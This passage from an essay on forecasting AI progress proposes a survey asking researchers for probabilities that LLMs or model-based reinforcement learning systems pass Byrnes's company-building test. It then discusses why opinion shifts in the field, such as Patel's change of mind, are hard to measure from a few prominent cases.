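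A useful survey would ask each researcher for three probabilities for the same year: that an LLM or its descendant has met Byrnes's company-building test, that a system built mainly on model-based reinforcement learning has met it, and that machines do most paid work. It would also need to ask how each researcher would classify a hybrid, because two people who expect the same machine could otherwise count it as different types.

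Such a survey would need repeating often. AAAI gathered its responses before models could solve unfamiliar games or do a large share of freelance projects, and some of those who doubted scaling have probably changed their minds since. Others may not have, just as Byrnes still held his view of LLMs in July 2026. People who announce a change of mind, as Patel did, attract more attention than those who haven't changed theirs, so a few well-known examples can't show how much opinion across the field has changed.
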